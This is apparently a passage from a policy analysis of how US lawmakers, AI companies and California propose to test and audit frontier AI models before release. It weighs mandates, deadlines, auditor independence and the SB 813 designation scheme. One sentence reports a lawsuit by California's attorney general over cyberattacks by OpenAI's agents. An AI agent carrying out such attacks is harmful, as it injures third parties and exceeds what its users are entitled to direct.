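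Supporters of a mandate say it would apply the same rules to every company. Gottheimer says voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight, and Anthropic wants a statutory process with clear standards. A law that required the same tests before every frontier release would have covered both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and a company with friends in government could not have simply declined testing. But the EPA enforced even its simple written rule on annual reports unevenly. A written rule makes unequal treatment easier to prove if outsiders can see the decisions.

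Another option is to keep testing voluntary but restrict the threat behind it. Congress could, for example, forbid export controls on a released model without a written finding of serious danger. This would take away officials' room for unrelated demands, but it could also remove a developer's reason to participate. In the earlier bargaining example, the developer without allies joined at a cost of $20 million because it saw a 10 percent chance of an order that would cost it $500 million. If the law reduced that possible loss to $100 million, refusing would cost it only $10 million on average, and it would stay out.

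The government would then have to give developers a reason to join, such as a limited safe harbor, or compel them to take part. This is the best argument for a mandate, but it supports only a narrow one. Congress could require testing for a short list of risks and let officials block a release only on stated grounds. The FDA managed without even that much compulsion, but food law already gave it power over unsafe products, and Congress has passed no comparable law for AI.

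### What developers want from Washington

| Proposal | Who tests or audits | Power to stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research centers as assessors | Defense-sponsored centers | None for the centers | Think-tank proposal |
| OpenAI's plan | CAISI and certified private assessors | None | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's plan | Government-run testing regime | Government can block or reverse a release | Company proposal |
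| American AI Security Act | NSA | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline | Referred to House committees |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside auditors | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Pending, with a rewrite under way |
| California's SB 813 | Private organizations designated by the state | None | Signed, takes effect January 1 |
| White House accord | Each company's outside auditor | None | Signed, voluntary |

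*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's June 2026 plan provision by provision. Under the plan, Congress would make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and, once it had enough staff, require it to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

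The deadline rule would protect companies from officials who delay one developer to help another. But as Khan points out, it also makes the review weakest when CAISI is busiest. A White House or Congress that wanted to make the requirement meaningless could underfund the center. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. Gottheimer's bill combines the two, allowing 30 days for review and a possible 30 more, then permitting release if the government still hasn't finished.

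OpenAI's plan would give it a predictable release date and, by overriding state laws on the same risks, one national rulebook. The company would also help develop the methods CAISI uses. Khan worries that a neutral law would in practice be an industry regime if industry shaped its tests. Stigler's example of truck limits raises the same concern. Khan also doubts that about five developers need a new market of private assessors, and thinks government testers might be quicker to organize and harder for industry to capture.

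OpenAI's plan would have the center's director report directly to the commerce secretary or another senior Cabinet official. This would raise the center's rank but make it no more independent of politics, since the commerce secretary signed the order against Fable 5. The plan also includes what Khan calls a "procurement gate," which presumably ties government purchases to its safety requirements. Congress could legitimately choose this, but it conflicts with a limit on using test results in procurement.

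Anthropic released a rival plan eight days after OpenAI's and days before its own models came under export controls. The plan calls for testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, with government power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. Anthropic would accept a stronger regulator in return for rules it could read beforehand, and its competitors would face the same tests. A large developer can also bear the cost more easily than a newcomer. Khan describes OpenAI's audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" for startups entering the frontier tier, and Anthropic's plan could cost those startups more.

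Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law has advanced furthest in Congress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved it in June. A statute would make the center harder to abolish or redirect by press release, but it would protect the center's independence only if it also specified who can choose the tests, change a finding or stop its publication.

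That month, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan also released a broader draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft grew into the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the bill would require outside audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk." Such a standard would give a company in Anthropic's position something definite to contest. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan was rewriting the bill, perhaps without Obernolte, to preserve stricter state laws.

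Congress had enacted none of these federal proposals by early December, and any bill still unpassed when the new Congress convenes in January will have to start again. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

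### Private auditors in California and the White House accord

California moved faster, with Governor Gavin Newsom signing SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations," which the state will designate for their expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework."

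The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains several of the safeguards discussed above. The state must publish its criteria, review them regularly and set out how an organization can lose its designation. A designated organization must be independent of the company it assesses in its operations and management. It may accept payment from that company at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The state must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. This should prevent any one developer from writing the standards alone, but established companies could still agree on standards that suit them all.

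SB 813 does not require developers to hire an auditor. The incentive to do so is legal, because an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case if someone sues over harm from a model. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Newsom later ordered the state to publish the designation criteria by May 1, 2027, instead of the start of 2028.

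Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned of a separate California regime. OpenAI could benefit from the litigation rule. In November, California's attorney general sued the company over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. OpenAI had supported the laws two months earlier, so the suit can't explain its support, but it is the kind of case in which an audit might help the company.

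Letting companies pay their own auditors remains a weakness even if fees tied to results are banned. Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Newsom's experts said the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to developers. Assignment would remove the pressure to please a client, but officials could then send a friendly auditor to one company and a harsh one to another. Assigning auditors at random from the licensed pool would reduce that risk.

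In *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Saxena reported in late November that Governor Newsom had drafted legislation to expand California's AI protections, including outside oversight and emergency shutdowns, and wanted it passed before he left office. State legislators were due back on December 7.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less demanding. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Microsoft, one of CAISI's five partner developers, did not sign.

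The accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Officials therefore can't reward or punish a company through the choice of auditor, and companies can publicly commit to safety on terms they largely control. But two signatories could hire auditors of very different rigor and both claim to have complied. The accord also subjects only developers to scrutiny, so its auditors would have no reason to examine how the government chose trusted partners or why it made one company wait longer than another.
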